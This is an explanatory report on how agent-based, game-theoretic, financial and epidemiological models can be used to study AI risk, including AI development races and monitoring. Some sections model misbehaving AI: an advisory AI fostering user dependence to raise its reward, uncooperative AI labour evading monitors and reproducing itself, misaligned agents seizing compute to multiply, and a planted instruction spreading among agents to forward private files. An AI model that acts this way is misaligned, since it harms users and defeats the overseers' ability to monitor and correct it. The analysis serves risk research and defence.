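One way to justify the rules that agents follow in a model is to take them from experiments with people. Axtell and Farmer describe a 2016 study by Cotla, who built agent-based models that reproduced laboratory experiments, then used them to forecast the results of a changed set-up before running it with human subjects. The forecasts agreed well with what people did. The choice of rule also sometimes matters little. Marco Pangallo, Torsten Heinrich and Farmer compared seven common ways of learning to play a game, and found that play settled down, or failed to, in broadly the same games under each. If a conclusion holds under all seven, researchers don't need to know which one people use.

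Checking this takes many runs because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of uncertain choices. With ten choices and three options for each, the model has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, versions. At one second per run, a computer could run each version once in about 16 hours. With twenty choices, it would need about 110 years.

### Parameters the data cannot pin down

After choosing the rules, the modeller has to set their parameters, such as how strongly traders react to a price rise. Calibration means choosing these values so that the model's output matches observed data. It can fail even if the rules are right, because several sets of values may produce the same data, which economists call an identification problem.

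*A Comparison of Economic Agent-Based Model Calibration Methods* (Platt, 2019) tested how well several methods could recover a model's parameters, using artificial data from models whose true parameters were known. The best method was Bayesian estimation, which starts with a range of plausible values and gives more weight to those that make the data more likely. Platt applied it to a model of the British housing market with roughly 100 parameters. When four were unknown, the estimates were reasonably close. When 19 were unknown, the method recovered only 11 reasonably well, and five were wrong by more than 35% of the range searched. Estimating parameters from real data would be harder, since no model of a housing market is exactly right.

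Wrong parameters can reverse a model's advice. Suppose that two AI companies each decide how many weeks to test a new model, using this rule:

testing time = a + b × (rival's testing time) + c × (public concern)

Public concern is a score from 1 to 3. Modellers can observe it and the testing times, but have to estimate a, b and c. Two very different settings fit equally well:

| | Companies match their rivals (a = 2, b = 0.5, c = 1) | Companies exploit their rivals' caution (a = 6, b = −0.5, c = 3) |
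|---|---|---|
| Both companies' testing when concern is 1 | 6 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Both companies' testing when concern is 2 | 8 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Both companies' testing when concern is 3 | 10 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Second company's testing when concern is 3 and a law makes the first test for 14 weeks | 12 weeks | 8 weeks |

In both settings, the companies end up testing for 4 + 2 × (public concern) weeks, so more years of the same kind of history would not help tell the settings apart. But the law directly changes only one company's behaviour. The other company, which may be in another country, tests for 2 + 0.5 × 14 + 3 = 12 weeks in the first setting and 6 − 0.5 × 14 + 9 = 8 weeks in the second. If the main danger comes from the least-tested model, the law reduces that danger in the first setting and increases it in the second.

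Defenders of ABMs point out that conventional models have identification problems too. Di Molfetta lists four kinds that DSGE models share, including parameters that have no effect on the data and parameters that matter only in combination. Modellers can also measure many values directly, such as the ages of homeowners, instead of inferring them from the aggregate outcome. In the example, they could look for a year in which one company changed its testing for a reason that did not affect the other, such as a staff strike. Platt used only one of the housing model's outputs and expects that more would help.

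### Many models for the same pattern

Modellers often defend an ABM by showing that it reproduces a "stylised fact", a pattern that appears consistently in real data. A common example is clustered volatility, the tendency of large price moves to come in bursts. The Santa Fe market produces it because traders switch between strategies. But Stefan Thurner, Farmer and John Geanakoplos produced it in a market where every trader judges shares by their fundamental value and can borrow. When they banned borrowing, the bursts disappeared. The two explanations suggest different policies, and a regulator can't tell from the pattern alone which one is right.

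Platt notes that very many models reproduce similar sets of stylised facts, often with quite different rules. Reproducing these facts is therefore weak evidence for any one model, though failing to reproduce them is good evidence against it. Likewise, if a simulated AI town develops gossip, inequality or crime, that is only weak evidence that the model behind it is right.

A stronger test is to match several patterns at once, and to match them quantitatively. Axtell and Farmer helped to build a model of the Washington, D.C. housing market that could in principle represent every household. It reproduced the price bubble of the 2000s and did reasonably well on the number of homes for sale, the time they took to sell and the size of loans relative to prices. It got the rate of home ownership wrong, almost certainly because the modellers had little data on renting. These results are much stronger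 evidence for the model than reproducing the bubble alone, and the error on home ownership shows where the model needs work. But the modellers knew the history they were trying to match, so the evidence is still weaker than a successful prediction.

### When policy changes behaviour

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that a model fitted to past behaviour can mislead policymakers, because people change how they make decisions when policy changes. In the example of the two AI companies, even the true values of a, b and c might no longer hold after the law passed. The second company might expect a similar law at home and start to lobby against it.

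The critique applies to epidemics too. People take precautions when infections rise and relax when they fall. *Spatial-SIR with Network Structure and Behavior* (2021) uses a simulated epidemic to argue that a policymaker who ignores these responses when timing lockdowns and reopenings can make very serious mistakes.

This objection applies fully to an ABM with fixed rules. *ADAGE* (2025) proposes letting agents relearn their rules whenever the policy changes, and letting the simulated policymaker adjust in turn. This helps if people keep the same goals and only look for new ways to achieve them. The modeller still has to specify those goals and how people learn, and a new policy might change these as well.

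Behaviour can also shift without any new policy. *The Importance of Social and Government Learning in Ex Ante Policy Evaluation* (2019) lists technological breakthroughs, institutional adjustments and cultural changes among the causes. Gradual disempowerment would involve all three at once, so a model calibrated on today's voters and workers could be badly wrong about it even without new laws.

### The record so far

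The best-known successful prediction by an agent-based model was about the NASDAQ stock exchange. In the late 1990s, regulators ordered NASDAQ to quote prices in cents instead of fractions of a dollar. NASDAQ commissioned a detailed model of its own market, calibrated with private trading data, and used it to predict the effects of the change. Axtell and Farmer report that most of the predictions came true, though they don't say how many failed or whether a simpler model would have done as well.

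In finance, one ABM fits the volatility of real prices substantially better than GARCH, the standard statistical model of how volatility changes over time. Outside economics, ABMs have become the usual way to model road traffic. The number of agents can also matter. When Axtell modelled how workers form firms, versions with up to hundreds of thousands of agents explained only some of the US data, while one with an agent for every US worker explained much more. A simulated town of ten AI agents may therefore miss effects that appear only in large populations.

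Forecasting whole economies is the most demanding test, and the results are respectable but modest. *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models* (2024) describes the most influential model, by Sebastian Poledna and colleagues, which represents the Austrian economy at full scale. On data the models had not been fitted to, its forecast errors were similar in size to those of DSGE models and of vector autoregressions, which predict each economic variable from the recent values of several. This does not mean the errors were small. Matching DSGE models is also a fairly low bar, since *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (2026) cites evidence that DSGE models do no better than simple benchmarks more than one quarter ahead.

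*Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (2024) extended such tests to 38 countries and included a very simple benchmark that predicts each quarter's change from the previous one. For Austria between 2015 and 2018, the new model predicted consumption well, but every model failed on investment.

Axtell and Farmer regard forecasting as an unsolved problem for ABMs. A conventional model can start from published totals such as GDP, but an ABM needs a starting state for every household and firm. Modellers rarely have that data, so they invent plausible details that add up to the right totals. If the details don't fit together, the simulated economy first has to adjust to its own starting point, which spoils the forecast.

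Agent-based modelling has had its clearest successes with markets and road traffic, where modellers have detailed records and can soon see whether they were right. Researchers studying a decades-long loss of human influence over institutions have neither detailed records nor quick feedback.

### Whether language models solve the rule-choice problem

Using language models as agents seems to avoid the problem of choosing among many possible behavioural rules, because nobody has to write the rules. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) makes this case. A conventional agent-based model shows what happens when agents do what the researcher programmed them to do, whereas the researcher doesn't directly control a language model's behaviour. A language model can also reason about a new policy instead of following a fixed rule, which should make it less vulnerable to the Lucas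 critique.

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, are much less hopeful. They reviewed 35 studies in which interacting language models represented people. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective checks, such as whether the agents seemed believable, and some asked a language model to judge this. None ran the sensitivity analysis needed to show which assumptions the results depended on, and most relied on a single run.

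They also found that researchers often checked the wrong features of their simulations. For example, researchers might simulate social media to test a new ranking algorithm, but check the simulation by comparing the style of its posts with the style of real posts. Unless the algorithm responds to style, it matters more whether the simulated users react to one another at the same times and for the same reasons as real users.

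The review covers papers found by March 2025. Some later work, such as the simulation of a Nepalese town, used repeated runs, but the town simulation's results depended on which language model the agents used. In another study, even the order of the options affected the results. The choice of model and the wording of the prompt therefore shape results as hand-written rules do, except that nobody can tell what they imply by reading them.

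Using language models to simulate people, then, mostly hides the problem of choosing the agents' rules, but using them to simulate AI agents partly solves it, because the simulation can run the same model that companies use. Researchers still have to choose the mix of models and each agent's instructions and memory, but they could in principle copy these from real deployments.

Language models also make it harder to test many versions of a simulation. Researchers might run 59,049 versions of a hand-written model in a day, but Larooij and Törnberg point out that simulations with language models need orders of magnitude more computing power. *On the limits of agency in agent-based models* (2024) suggests having a language model decide for each type of person instead of each individual. This allows much larger populations, but it removes some of the differences between individuals that can determine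 whether a strike or bank run spreads.

### What simulations of AI risk could borrow

The easiest habit to adopt is comparing every result with a simple baseline. Researchers could replace the language models with agents that choose at random or copy their neighbours, and see what changes. On the German wikis, a simple copying rule reproduced most of the uneven attention that might otherwise have looked like social organisation. If a crash or a norm also appears among zero-intelligence agents, the rules of the market probably caused it rather than the models' reasoning, so retraining the models may not prevent it.

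Modellers should make their predictions before the outcome is known, as they did at NASDAQ. Platforms for AI agents often change their fees, rankings or posting limits, and each change is a chance to test a simulation. Researchers could publish the expected effect beforehand, with an error range and the forecast of a simple baseline. A bad record on such changes would be a strong reason to distrust a forecast for 2050, though a good record would not validate it.

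Researchers should also vary the rules and report when the conclusion changes. With language models, this means trying different models, prompts and orders of action, even if the budget allows only a small sample of the combinations. In the example of the two AI companies, the useful finding is that the law's effect depends on whether b is positive or negative. A regulator who knows this can try to measure b before acting, instead of relying on a forecast of 12 weeks without knowing how fragile it is.

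Finally, other researchers need access to a model's code. Larooij and Törnberg describe a replication crisis in which researchers could almost never reproduce published ABMs, and some findings turned out to be caused by software bugs. The economist at Economist Writing Every Day reviewed at least 100 ABM papers in five years and recalls learning nothing from any of them. Many described their outputs at length but barely described the rules that produced them. A simulation of AI agents should come with its code, prompts, exact model versions and complete logs, because once a company retires the model, the logs may be the only part anyone can still check.

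## Economic and evolutionary models in place of experiments

A formal model describes companies, voters or AI agents with a few equations. If it has only two or three parameters, researchers can often solve it with algebra and find the outcome for every parameter value at once, whereas an agent-based simulation shows outcomes only for the values they run. Researchers can also build a formal model before any data exist, which helps them study events that have not happened yet.

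### What a model can establish without data

In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early model of a race to build powerful AI. Teams differ in skill, and each decides how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the best combination of skill and speed wins, and the less careful it was, the more likely a disaster becomes. Extra teams and hostility between teams can both increase the danger. Surprisingly, the danger also grows when teams know more about one another's abilities.

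This shows that sensible teams could race into a disaster none of them wants, and that an extra competitor can raise the risk. It doesn't show how likely the disaster is or whether real teams behave this way.

A model can also show which quantity decides the outcome. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) considers an AI that can only give advice and earns a reward when its user approves. The AI can simply answer, or it can also make the user more dependent on it, which increases its reward only later. In one worked example, simply answering is the AI's best strategy if a session lasts 15 rounds, but building dependence is better if it lasts 16. Real assistants won't switch at exactly 16 rounds, and Oberman calls the equation for reliance "deliberately a caricature". But the proof gives testers a reason to study long relationships separately, because an AI that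 simply answers in short sessions may have an incentive to build dependence in longer ones.

### A race between careful and careless developers

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman assumed that teams work out their best strategy. Evolutionary game theory, which biologists developed in the 1970s to study contests between animals, assumes instead that successful behaviour spreads. It spreads among companies because they copy rivals that earn more. In *To regulate or not* (2019), Han, Pereira and colleagues used this approach to ask when careful AI developers would survive.

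In the basic model, two companies race to finish W development steps and win a prize B. A safe company completes one step per round. An unsafe company skips safety checks and completes s steps per round, but with probability p it has a disaster and loses everything it has earned. Companies also earn a little at each step, and safe ones pay for their precautions, but these sums hardly matter if the prize is large and the race is short.

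Let V be the prize divided by the number of steps, B/W. The average earnings per round are then approximately:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe company | V/2 | 0 |
| Unsafe company | (1 − p) × s × V | (1 − p) × s × V/2 |

Two companies of the same type share the prize. If their types differ, the faster company takes all of it. The factor s appears because an unsafe company finishes and earns the prize in fewer rounds.

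Companies do better if all of them are safe than if all are unsafe when V/2 is greater than (1 − p) × s × V/2. Dividing both sides by V/2 gives 1 > (1 − p) × s, or

p > 1 − 1/s.

To find out which behaviour spreads, Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 companies that usually copy higher earners and occasionally try another strategy at random. In such a population, safe conduct has the advantage if it earns more against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals. That requires V/2 + 0 to exceed (1 − p) × s × V + (1 − p) × s × V/2, which simplifies to 1 > 3 × (1 − p) × s, or

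p > 1 − 1/(3s).

The second threshold is always higher than the first. If unsafe companies move 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between these thresholds, companies would earn more if everyone were safe, but unsafe conduct spreads anyway. At p = 60%, for example, two safe companies earn 0.5V each and two unsafe ones earn 0.3V each, but an unsafe company with a safe rival earns 0.6V.

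In the part of this range where p is below 1 − 1/(2s), or 67% here, a company gains by cutting corners even if its rival is safe, so an agreement to be careful needs penalties. Between 67% and 78%, no company gains by being the first to cut corners, but companies might still do so because a safe company with an unsafe rival earns nothing. A credible promise to be careful could be enough in that case.

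Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, reports that later versions of the model support this use of agreements. In these versions, companies could choose whether to sign a binding safety agreement, and only those that broke one were sanctioned. This produced good outcomes and avoided the main drawback of punishing every risk-taker, which was that it held back innovation when the extra speed was worth the risk.

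More competitors make the problem worse. With five companies instead of two, the lower threshold stays at 33% but the upper one rises to 94%, because it becomes more likely that at least one company is unsafe and wins.

In a very long race, the earnings at each step matter more than the distant prize, so speed matters much less and the chance that someone detects unsafe conduct matters more. Han and colleagues found that the dilemma can then reverse. At fairly low levels of risk, companies stay safe even though they would earn more by taking risks, so a regulator might want to encourage risk-taking.

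Part of that conclusion depends on how the model treats companies that start out safe and then copy their rival's previous move. Against an unsafe rival, these copiers are unsafe for nearly the whole race, yet their payoffs don't include the risk of disaster. With the paper's example values and no monitoring, copiers have the advantage over unsafe companies once p exceeds 25%, although safety gives higher payoffs only above 50%. If copiers faced the same risk of disaster as their rivals, both thresholds would be 50%, and the reversed dilemma would disappear in this comparison.

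### Cooperative and uncooperative AI labour

Selection can also act on AI systems themselves. In 2026 EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, modelled what might happen as AI does more of the work of building new AI. It calls some of this work uncooperative, meaning that it is misbehaviour a good enough audit would flag and that it tends to produce the same trait in later systems. The model follows q, the uncooperative share of all AI labour:

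q′ = γ × (U/F − q)

Here F is all new AI labour, U is the uncooperative part of it, and γ is the rate at which new systems replace old ones. The share q therefore moves towards the uncooperative share of new labour. The change q′ is measured against the growth of AI labour instead of calendar time, so a fast boom and a slow one follow the same path.

Once AI labour far exceeds human labour, the uncooperative part of new labour is

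U = (1 − f) × [k × (1 − q) + r × q]

The first term in the square brackets is leakage. A fraction k of cooperative work accidentally produces uncooperative systems, for example because developers don't fully understand their training methods. The second term is reproduction, where r is how well uncooperative labour copies itself compared with cooperative labour. Developers prevent a fraction f of the total by finding and fixing misbehaviour.

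That fraction depends on a second race, in which people and cooperative AI build better monitoring while uncooperative AI finds ways to evade it. Systems also become harder to monitor as they grow more complex, even if none of them tries to hide anything.

With EleutherAI's central estimates, the uncooperative share starts at 5% and settles at about 25%. At that share, 75 of every 100 units of labour are cooperative, and leakage of 6.2% turns about 4.7 of them into uncooperative labour. The 25 uncooperative units reproduce themselves, which brings the uncooperative total to about 29.7. Monitoring by then covers about 34% of misbehaviour, and developers have fixed a little over half of what it covers, so f is about 19% and about 24 uncooperative units remain. Some fixes discard work, which reduces total production to about 96 units. The uncooperative share is therefore still 24/96, or 25%.

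This balance is fragile, as changing only the leakage rate shows:

| Leakage from cooperative AI work | Uncooperative share in the long run |
|---|---|
| 3% | Just under 10% |
| 6.2% (central estimate) | About 25% |
| 8.3% | 100% |

The last two leakage rates are the ends of the range EleutherAI got by calibrating leakage to current data. EleutherAI doesn't trust the model when the uncooperative share is large, so the 100% figure is best read as a failure of containment. Even so, the available evidence is consistent with both a stable minority of uncooperative labour and a takeover.

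The result depends as much on other estimates. The share would stay below 10%, EleutherAI's somewhat arbitrary threshold for high risk, if there were about three times as much monitoring, if fixes were about six times as fast, or if r were below 0.7. EleutherAI had little evidence about r and set it to 1, which gives neither side an advantage. Most of today's misbehaviour isn't self-propagating, but EleutherAI treated all of it as if it were because it expects this to change. If only a tenth were self-propagating, the long-run share would be around 1.5%. When EleutherAI drew its most uncertain parameters at random from wide ranges, the share stayed below 10% in 35% of simulations.

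The model also indicates how useful observed misbehaviour might be as a warning sign. When AI labour catches up with human labour, the chance of staying below 10% rises from 35% to 60% if developers observe no more misbehaviour than today, and falls to 29% if they observe more. But every safe path in the simulations had an unsafe counterpart with nearly the same observed misbehaviour throughout, so a good record can't prove that a path is safe.

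Existing data support one of the model's predictions, that newer audits should find more misbehaviour in the same AI model. In successive system cards, Anthropic has re-scored some older models with newer versions of Petri, an auditing tool, and the same models tend to score worse. EleutherAI calls this a "postdiction", since the data already existed. The result is weak support for the rest of the theory, because anyone who expects auditing tools to improve would predict the same thing. Anthropic also used different AI judges each time, and later judges may have been stricter.

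A riskier prediction is that the trend in observed misbehaviour will bend upwards as AI takes over more of the development work, unless developers do more to prevent it. EleutherAI also expects researchers to then find misbehaviour passing from one system to another. A trend that stayed flat without extra effort from developers would count against the model.

### A threshold in the number of agents

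*Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) applies population biology to misaligned agents that obtain computing resources without permission and use them to run more agents. The population grows if the agents' attempts succeed often enough for additions to exceed losses. If agents work alone, their success rate doesn't depend on how many there are. If they cooperate, a larger group may succeed more often, so a small group could die out while a larger group of identical agents keeps growing. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, and it also occurs in animals that survive better in groups.

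In Crawley and Tanaka's illustration, a group of 16 agents succeeds 10% of the time but needs a 20% success rate to replace its losses. Each doubling of the group removes about 2.4% of the remaining failures. Reducing failures from 90% to 80% therefore takes nearly five doublings, so the group reaches the threshold at about 463 agents.

Small errors in these inputs change the threshold enormously:

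| Change to the illustration | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 463 agents |
| Group needs an 18% success rate | About 230 |
| Group needs a 22% success rate | About 950 |
| Each doubling removes 1.7% of remaining failures | About 1,780 |
| Each doubling removes 4.7% of remaining failures | About 90 |

Crawley and Tanaka got the figures of 1.7% and 4.7% by trying to fit the model to a software-security benchmark with results for one, four and 16 agents. The figures differ only because the agents used different amounts of reasoning, and the benchmark doesn't measure whether agents can add to their own numbers. The other inputs would also take a lot of work to estimate accurately. An error of two percentage points in the 10% success rate would also roughly halve or double the threshold, and measuring that rate to within two points with 95% confidence takes about 860 attempts.

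There may be no threshold. If all agents have to report to one coordinator with limited capacity, extra agents may never help enough for the group to grow. If agents in large groups interfere with each other, there can be an upper threshold as well as a lower one.

Crawley and Tanaka present the model as a framework for discussion, not a precise forecast. Its useful lesson is that a test in which 16 agents fail to spread doesn't show that 1,000 would fail. Crawley and Tanaka recommend that developers gradually increase the number of agents in controlled environments and measure how the success rate changes. This makes sense even if the threshold of 463 is badly wrong.

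### False precision from borrowed numbers

A model can look much better supported than it is when its parameters come from studies of something else. In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) tries to estimate when people would irreversibly lose control of their institutions. "Policy myopia" is the tendency to deal with visible crises and neglect slower problems. Sahoo argues that AI systems that amplify outrage would make this worse. In this account, governments would hand more decisions to AI, officials would lose the ability to make them, and eventually nobody could take them back.

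The central equation is

next year's human capacity = this year's capacity × (1 − 0.08 × D − 0.09 if the capacity goes unused)

where D is the share of decisions that governments delegate to AI. Nothing in the equation can increase capacity. Sahoo has therefore assumed that capacity will decline, and the simulation can only show how fast.

Sahoo reports that the loss of human capacity becomes irreversible after 18 years, give or take three, but other parameter values in the same paper give anywhere from 8 to 50 years. The date also depends on how far capacity must fall before the loss is irreversible. If governments delegate everything and human capacity goes unused, capacity falls below half its starting level after four years and below a tenth after 13.

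The 8% and 9% come from research on topics such as prison privatisation, outsourced manufacturing and individual memory. One source for how quickly unused skills fade is the paper "No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory". Sahoo also converts losses of 5% to 20% a month into an annual loss of 8% to 12%, although losing 10% a month compounds to a loss of 72% a year.

The historical evidence has similar problems. Sahoo calculates that the US government spent $150 billion on prevention in 2007 and says this was about 86% of federal spending, but total federal spending that year was more than $2 trillion.

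Sahoo describes the endpoint as robust because capacity collapses at slow, medium and fast rates of decline. But all three versions use the same equation, so all three had to end in collapse. If institutions lost 17% of their capacity each year but also rebuilt 10% of whatever was missing, through hiring and training, capacity would settle at 0.10/(0.10 + 0.17), or 37%. That would still be a serious loss, but the important question would be how fast institutions can rebuild, which Sahoo's equation leaves out.

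### Whether the conclusions are built into the assumptions

A formal model's conclusions follow entirely from its assumptions, but people often don't know what their assumptions imply until they do the algebra. The harder problem is that modellers choose many assumptions for convenience, and a conclusion may depend on one of these.

Researchers usually respond by building several models with different simplifications and trusting the conclusions the models share. In 1966 the biologist Richard Levins summed this up as "our truth is the intersection of independent lies".

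The following table illustrates this with the race model. Han and colleagues calculated the first two rows, and the others come from changing one assumption in their payoffs. In every row, unsafe companies move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones.

| Assumption | Safety is better overall if p exceeds | Safe conduct spreads if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Two companies, winner takes all | 33% | 78% |
| Five companies, winner takes all | 33% | 94% |
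| Two companies, and the slower one still gets a quarter of the prize | 33% | 60% |
| Two companies, and a survivor can claim the prize after a rival's disaster | 58% | 59% |
| Two companies, and an unsafe race also has a chance p of costing outsiders ten times the prize | 3% | 78% |

Every version has a range where unsafe conduct spreads although safety would be better, but the width of that range varies from 1 to 75 percentage points. It nearly disappears in the fourth row because a safe company can win there if its unsafe rival has a disaster. Under the original payoffs, the safe company gets nothing even if that happens.

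The last row matters most for policy. Han and colleagues count only the companies' own earnings as welfare, so they recommend against regulating unsafe conduct when the chance of disaster is below 33%, because the extra speed is worth the risk to the companies. If a disaster also costs outsiders ten times the prize, that threshold falls to 3%.

The finding that extra competitors increase the danger has better support. It appears both in this model, where companies copy one another, and in the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, where teams calculate their best strategy. But both models assume that the winner takes the whole prize, and their agreement is no evidence that this assumption is true. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, point out that most models of AI races make the same assumption, although open and proprietary AI models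 already exist side by side. They add that these race models usually leave out users, whose trust could speed up a race or slow it down.

Formal models are therefore more useful for deciding what to measure than for forecasting. In the race model, it would help to know how much a company earns if it finishes second, and whether one company's disaster would also ruin its competitors. Researchers could study the first question now by tracking how revenue shifts after a rival releases a better AI model. For the uncooperative share of AI labour, EleutherAI recommends that developers preserve old AI models, the settings they worked in and the audits of the time. Later audits could then show how much misbehaviour the earlier ones missed. The probability of a disaster is much harder to measure because data on a technology's risks are usually scarce early in its development, as Han notes.

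## Methods from finance and epidemiology

Formal models of AI races and misaligned agents mostly use guessed parameters. Bank supervisors and epidemiologists also use simple equations, but they can often estimate the parameters from records of loans or infections. Their stress tests, network contagion models and reproduction numbers could apply to groups of AI agents.

### Stress tests

A stress test estimates whether a bank could survive a particular disaster, such as a deep recession. A model uses the bank's balance sheet to estimate its losses in that scenario. The supervisor subtracts these losses from the bank's capital, which absorbs losses before creditors lose anything, and compares the remaining capital with a required minimum.

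For example, suppose a bank has $100 billion in loans and $8 billion in capital, of which it must keep at least $4 billion. In the scenario, borrowers default on 6% of the loans and the bank recovers half of what they owe. The bank loses 100 × 0.06 × 0.5 = $3 billion. It still has $5 billion in capital, so it passes.

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), who work at the Federal Reserve, adapt this formula to AI agents. They multiply the probability of a harmful action by its severity and by how much the agent can reach, but they find no good equivalent of capital. A bank's capital covers any kind of loss because every loss is in dollars, whereas backups help if an agent deletes files but not if it leaks them. A stress test for agents would therefore need a separate result for each kind of harm.

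Nagaraj and Lee recommend running two tests and comparing the results. The first adds up what each agent could do and what its safeguards could stop. The second predicts total harm from a few easily observed facts, such as how many agents share a model and how many steps they take between human checks. If the results differ, the second test is probably missing some route by which harm spreads. If the results agree, that is less reassuring than Nagaraj and Lee suggest, because both tests could miss the same route.

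Testing banks one at a time also misses how they affect each other. If several banks sell the same bonds to raise cash, the price falls and all of them lose more. The Bank of England has run a system-wide stress test for this reason. According to *Bank of England mustering unit to model system-wide stresses*, a Risk.net report, the Bank then began setting up a permanent team of roughly six to ten people, who would start by building agent-based models of how market participants interact.

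### Network contagion models

A network contagion model simulates how losses spread between banks. Its inputs are each bank's capital and the debts between banks. The modeller makes one bank fail and subtracts its unpaid debts from its creditors' capital. Any creditor that runs out of capital fails too, and the modeller repeats the step until no more banks fail. The output is a list of failed banks and their losses.

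Here is a small example, in which bank A fails and failed banks repay nothing:

| Bank | Capital | Debts to other banks |
|---|---|---|
| A | None left | $10 billion to B, $4 billion to C |
| B | $8 billion | $5 billion to C |
| C | $7 billion | $3 billion to D |
| D | $5 billion | None |

B loses $10 billion and fails. C loses $4 billion and survives at first, but B's failure costs it another $5 billion, so it fails too. D loses $3 billion and survives. A supervisor who checked only C's loan to A would have thought C was safe.

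Extra links between banks can either contain a failure or spread it. If bank A defaults on $14 billion that it borrowed equally from seven banks, each with $5 billion of capital, every lender loses $2 billion and survives. If the debt is $42 billion instead, each lender loses $6 billion and all seven fail. Had a single bank lent A the whole $42 billion, only that bank would have failed directly.

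In a version for AI, the links would be dependencies instead of debts. A travel agent's software might depend on one company's language model, another company's search tool and replies from hotels' agents. The equivalent of capital would be the ability to keep working without one of them, for example by switching to a second supplier. The calculation would be easy, but somebody would first have to record the dependencies.

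### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists summarise how a disease spreads with the reproduction number R, the average number of people whom one infected person infects. In the simplest case, the inputs are the average number of contacts and the probability of transmission to each:

R = contacts × probability of transmission

Suppose somebody plants a harmful instruction in one AI agent's messages, such as an order to forward private files and pass the instruction on. Each agent that obeys sends it to an average of 20 randomly chosen contacts, and each contact has a 4% chance of obeying. R, the average number of contacts who obey per sender, is then 20 × 0.04 = 0.8. If the first agent obeys, an average of 0.8 others obey next, then 0.64, and so on. The instruction dies out after an average of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 agents have obeyed it, including the first.

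If the probability is 6%, R is 1.2 and the instruction can spread widely. Let S be the share of agents that a large outbreak eventually reaches. An agent escapes only if none of its infected contacts passes the instruction on. It would receive R × S successful transmissions on average, so its chance of receiving none is about e^(−R × S). That chance must equal the share of agents that escape, 1 − S, which gives the standard final-size equation:

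S = 1 − e^(−R × S)

With R at 1.2, the solution is about 31%.

| Probability of transmission | R | Share of agents reached in a large outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.8 | Close to zero |
| 5% | 1.0 | Close to zero |
| 6% | 1.2 | 31% |
| 8% | 1.6 | 64% |
| 10% | 2.0 | 80% |

An instruction can die out early even when R is above 1. In this model, an instruction that starts with one random agent has a 31% chance of spreading widely when R is 1.2. Someone who tested it once and saw it die out could easily conclude that the population was safe.

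Nagaraj and Lee apply this threshold to agents that share a model. They borrow it from percolation theory, which studies when scattered connections join into one large cluster. The threshold suggests two ways to prevent large outbreaks. One is to use more varied models, so that an instruction that works on one agent often fails on the next. If R is 1.2, making just over a sixth of agents immune would bring it below 1, provided the immune agents were spread at random. The other is to divide the agents into groups that can't contact each other. With four equal groups and still 20 contacts per agent, an outbreak that starts in one group reaches at most about 8% of all agents. But an attacker who plants the instruction in all four groups could still reach 31%.

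Agents can also spread harm by persuading each other, without any technical attack. Nagaraj and Lee show that the reproduction numbers (R) for the two routes add up under certain conditions. For example, if technical attacks have an R of 0.7 and persuasion has an R of 0.5, each would die out alone, but their combined R of 1.2 is high enough for harm to keep spreading. A company that tested only for technical attacks would wrongly conclude that the harm would die out.

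Averages can also be badly misleading if some agents have many more contacts than others. Suppose 90% of agents have ten contacts and 10% have 110, so the average is still 20. The agents with the most contacts are more likely to receive the instruction, and they pass it on to more agents when they do. An agent reached through a random contact has, on average, 64 further contacts, so a transmission probability of 4% gives an R of about 2.6, instead of the 0.8 calculated from the average of 20.

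Testers could measure the probability of transmission in a sandbox, but they would need about 1,800 independent trials to estimate a rate near 5% to within one percentage point. They can get the number and pattern of contacts only from records of real use. Both the probability and the contacts can change during an outbreak, because developers may block the instruction and attackers may rewrite it.

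### Measuring monoculture

Monoculture is the dependence of many actors on the same model or supplier, so that their errors coincide. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, propose an AI Monoculture Index for financial markets, which multiplies three quantities:

- the share of institutions that use AI
- the correlation between their AI systems' signals
- the strength of feedback, meaning how far AI predictions change the things they predict

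The three estimates are 0.70, 0.60 and 0.28, which give an index of about 0.12. Adjusting the index for how strongly trades move prices gives a number r between 0.15 and 0.35. Each dollar of loss leads to another r dollars of loss, which lead to r² more, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − r) dollars. On these figures, AI would make losses in a severe market fall 18% to 54% larger.

The evidence for these estimates is weaker than the size of the dataset suggests. Meng and Chen used 99.5 million records of American fund managers' holdings from 2013 to 2024. In their main comparison, the average similarity between two managers' portfolios rose from 0.089 before late 2016 to 0.100 afterwards, on a scale where 1 means identical proportions. But they inferred the 70% adoption figure from trends in this convergence instead of counting AI users. That is close to circular, since portfolios could have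 become more alike for other reasons. Meng and Chen tested several of these and accept that they could not rule out all of them. The holdings data are also quarterly, so they can't show whether AI systems sell together within minutes.

Another limitation is that the index is zero whenever feedback is zero, even if every firm uses the same model. An outage at that model's supplier could still stop all of them at once.

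Nagaraj and Lee use expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst few percent of cases, which can include such a failure. Suppose ordinary faults cost $1 per agent per day, and on 1% of days a flaw in the shared model costs every agent another $100. Across many agents, the expected shortfall for the worst 5% of days is 1 + 100 × 0.01/0.05, or $21 per agent. If the flaw affected each agent independently, the cost would be close to $2 per agent every day. Adding more agents would not reduce the $21, because the shared flaw would affect them too.

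Nagaraj and Lee prove that agents can have correlated failures even if they all run on different models. In a simple example, each agent causes one unit of harm by itself, plus a fraction of the average harm its peers cause, because it partly copies them. If the fraction is 0.2, average harm is 1/(1 − 0.2), or 1.25 units. If agents rely on each other more in a crisis and the fraction rises to 0.8, average harm rises to 5 units. An index of shared models would not measure this risk. Nagaraj and Lee suggest designing agents that don't defer more to each other under stress, or separating them into groups that face different conditions.

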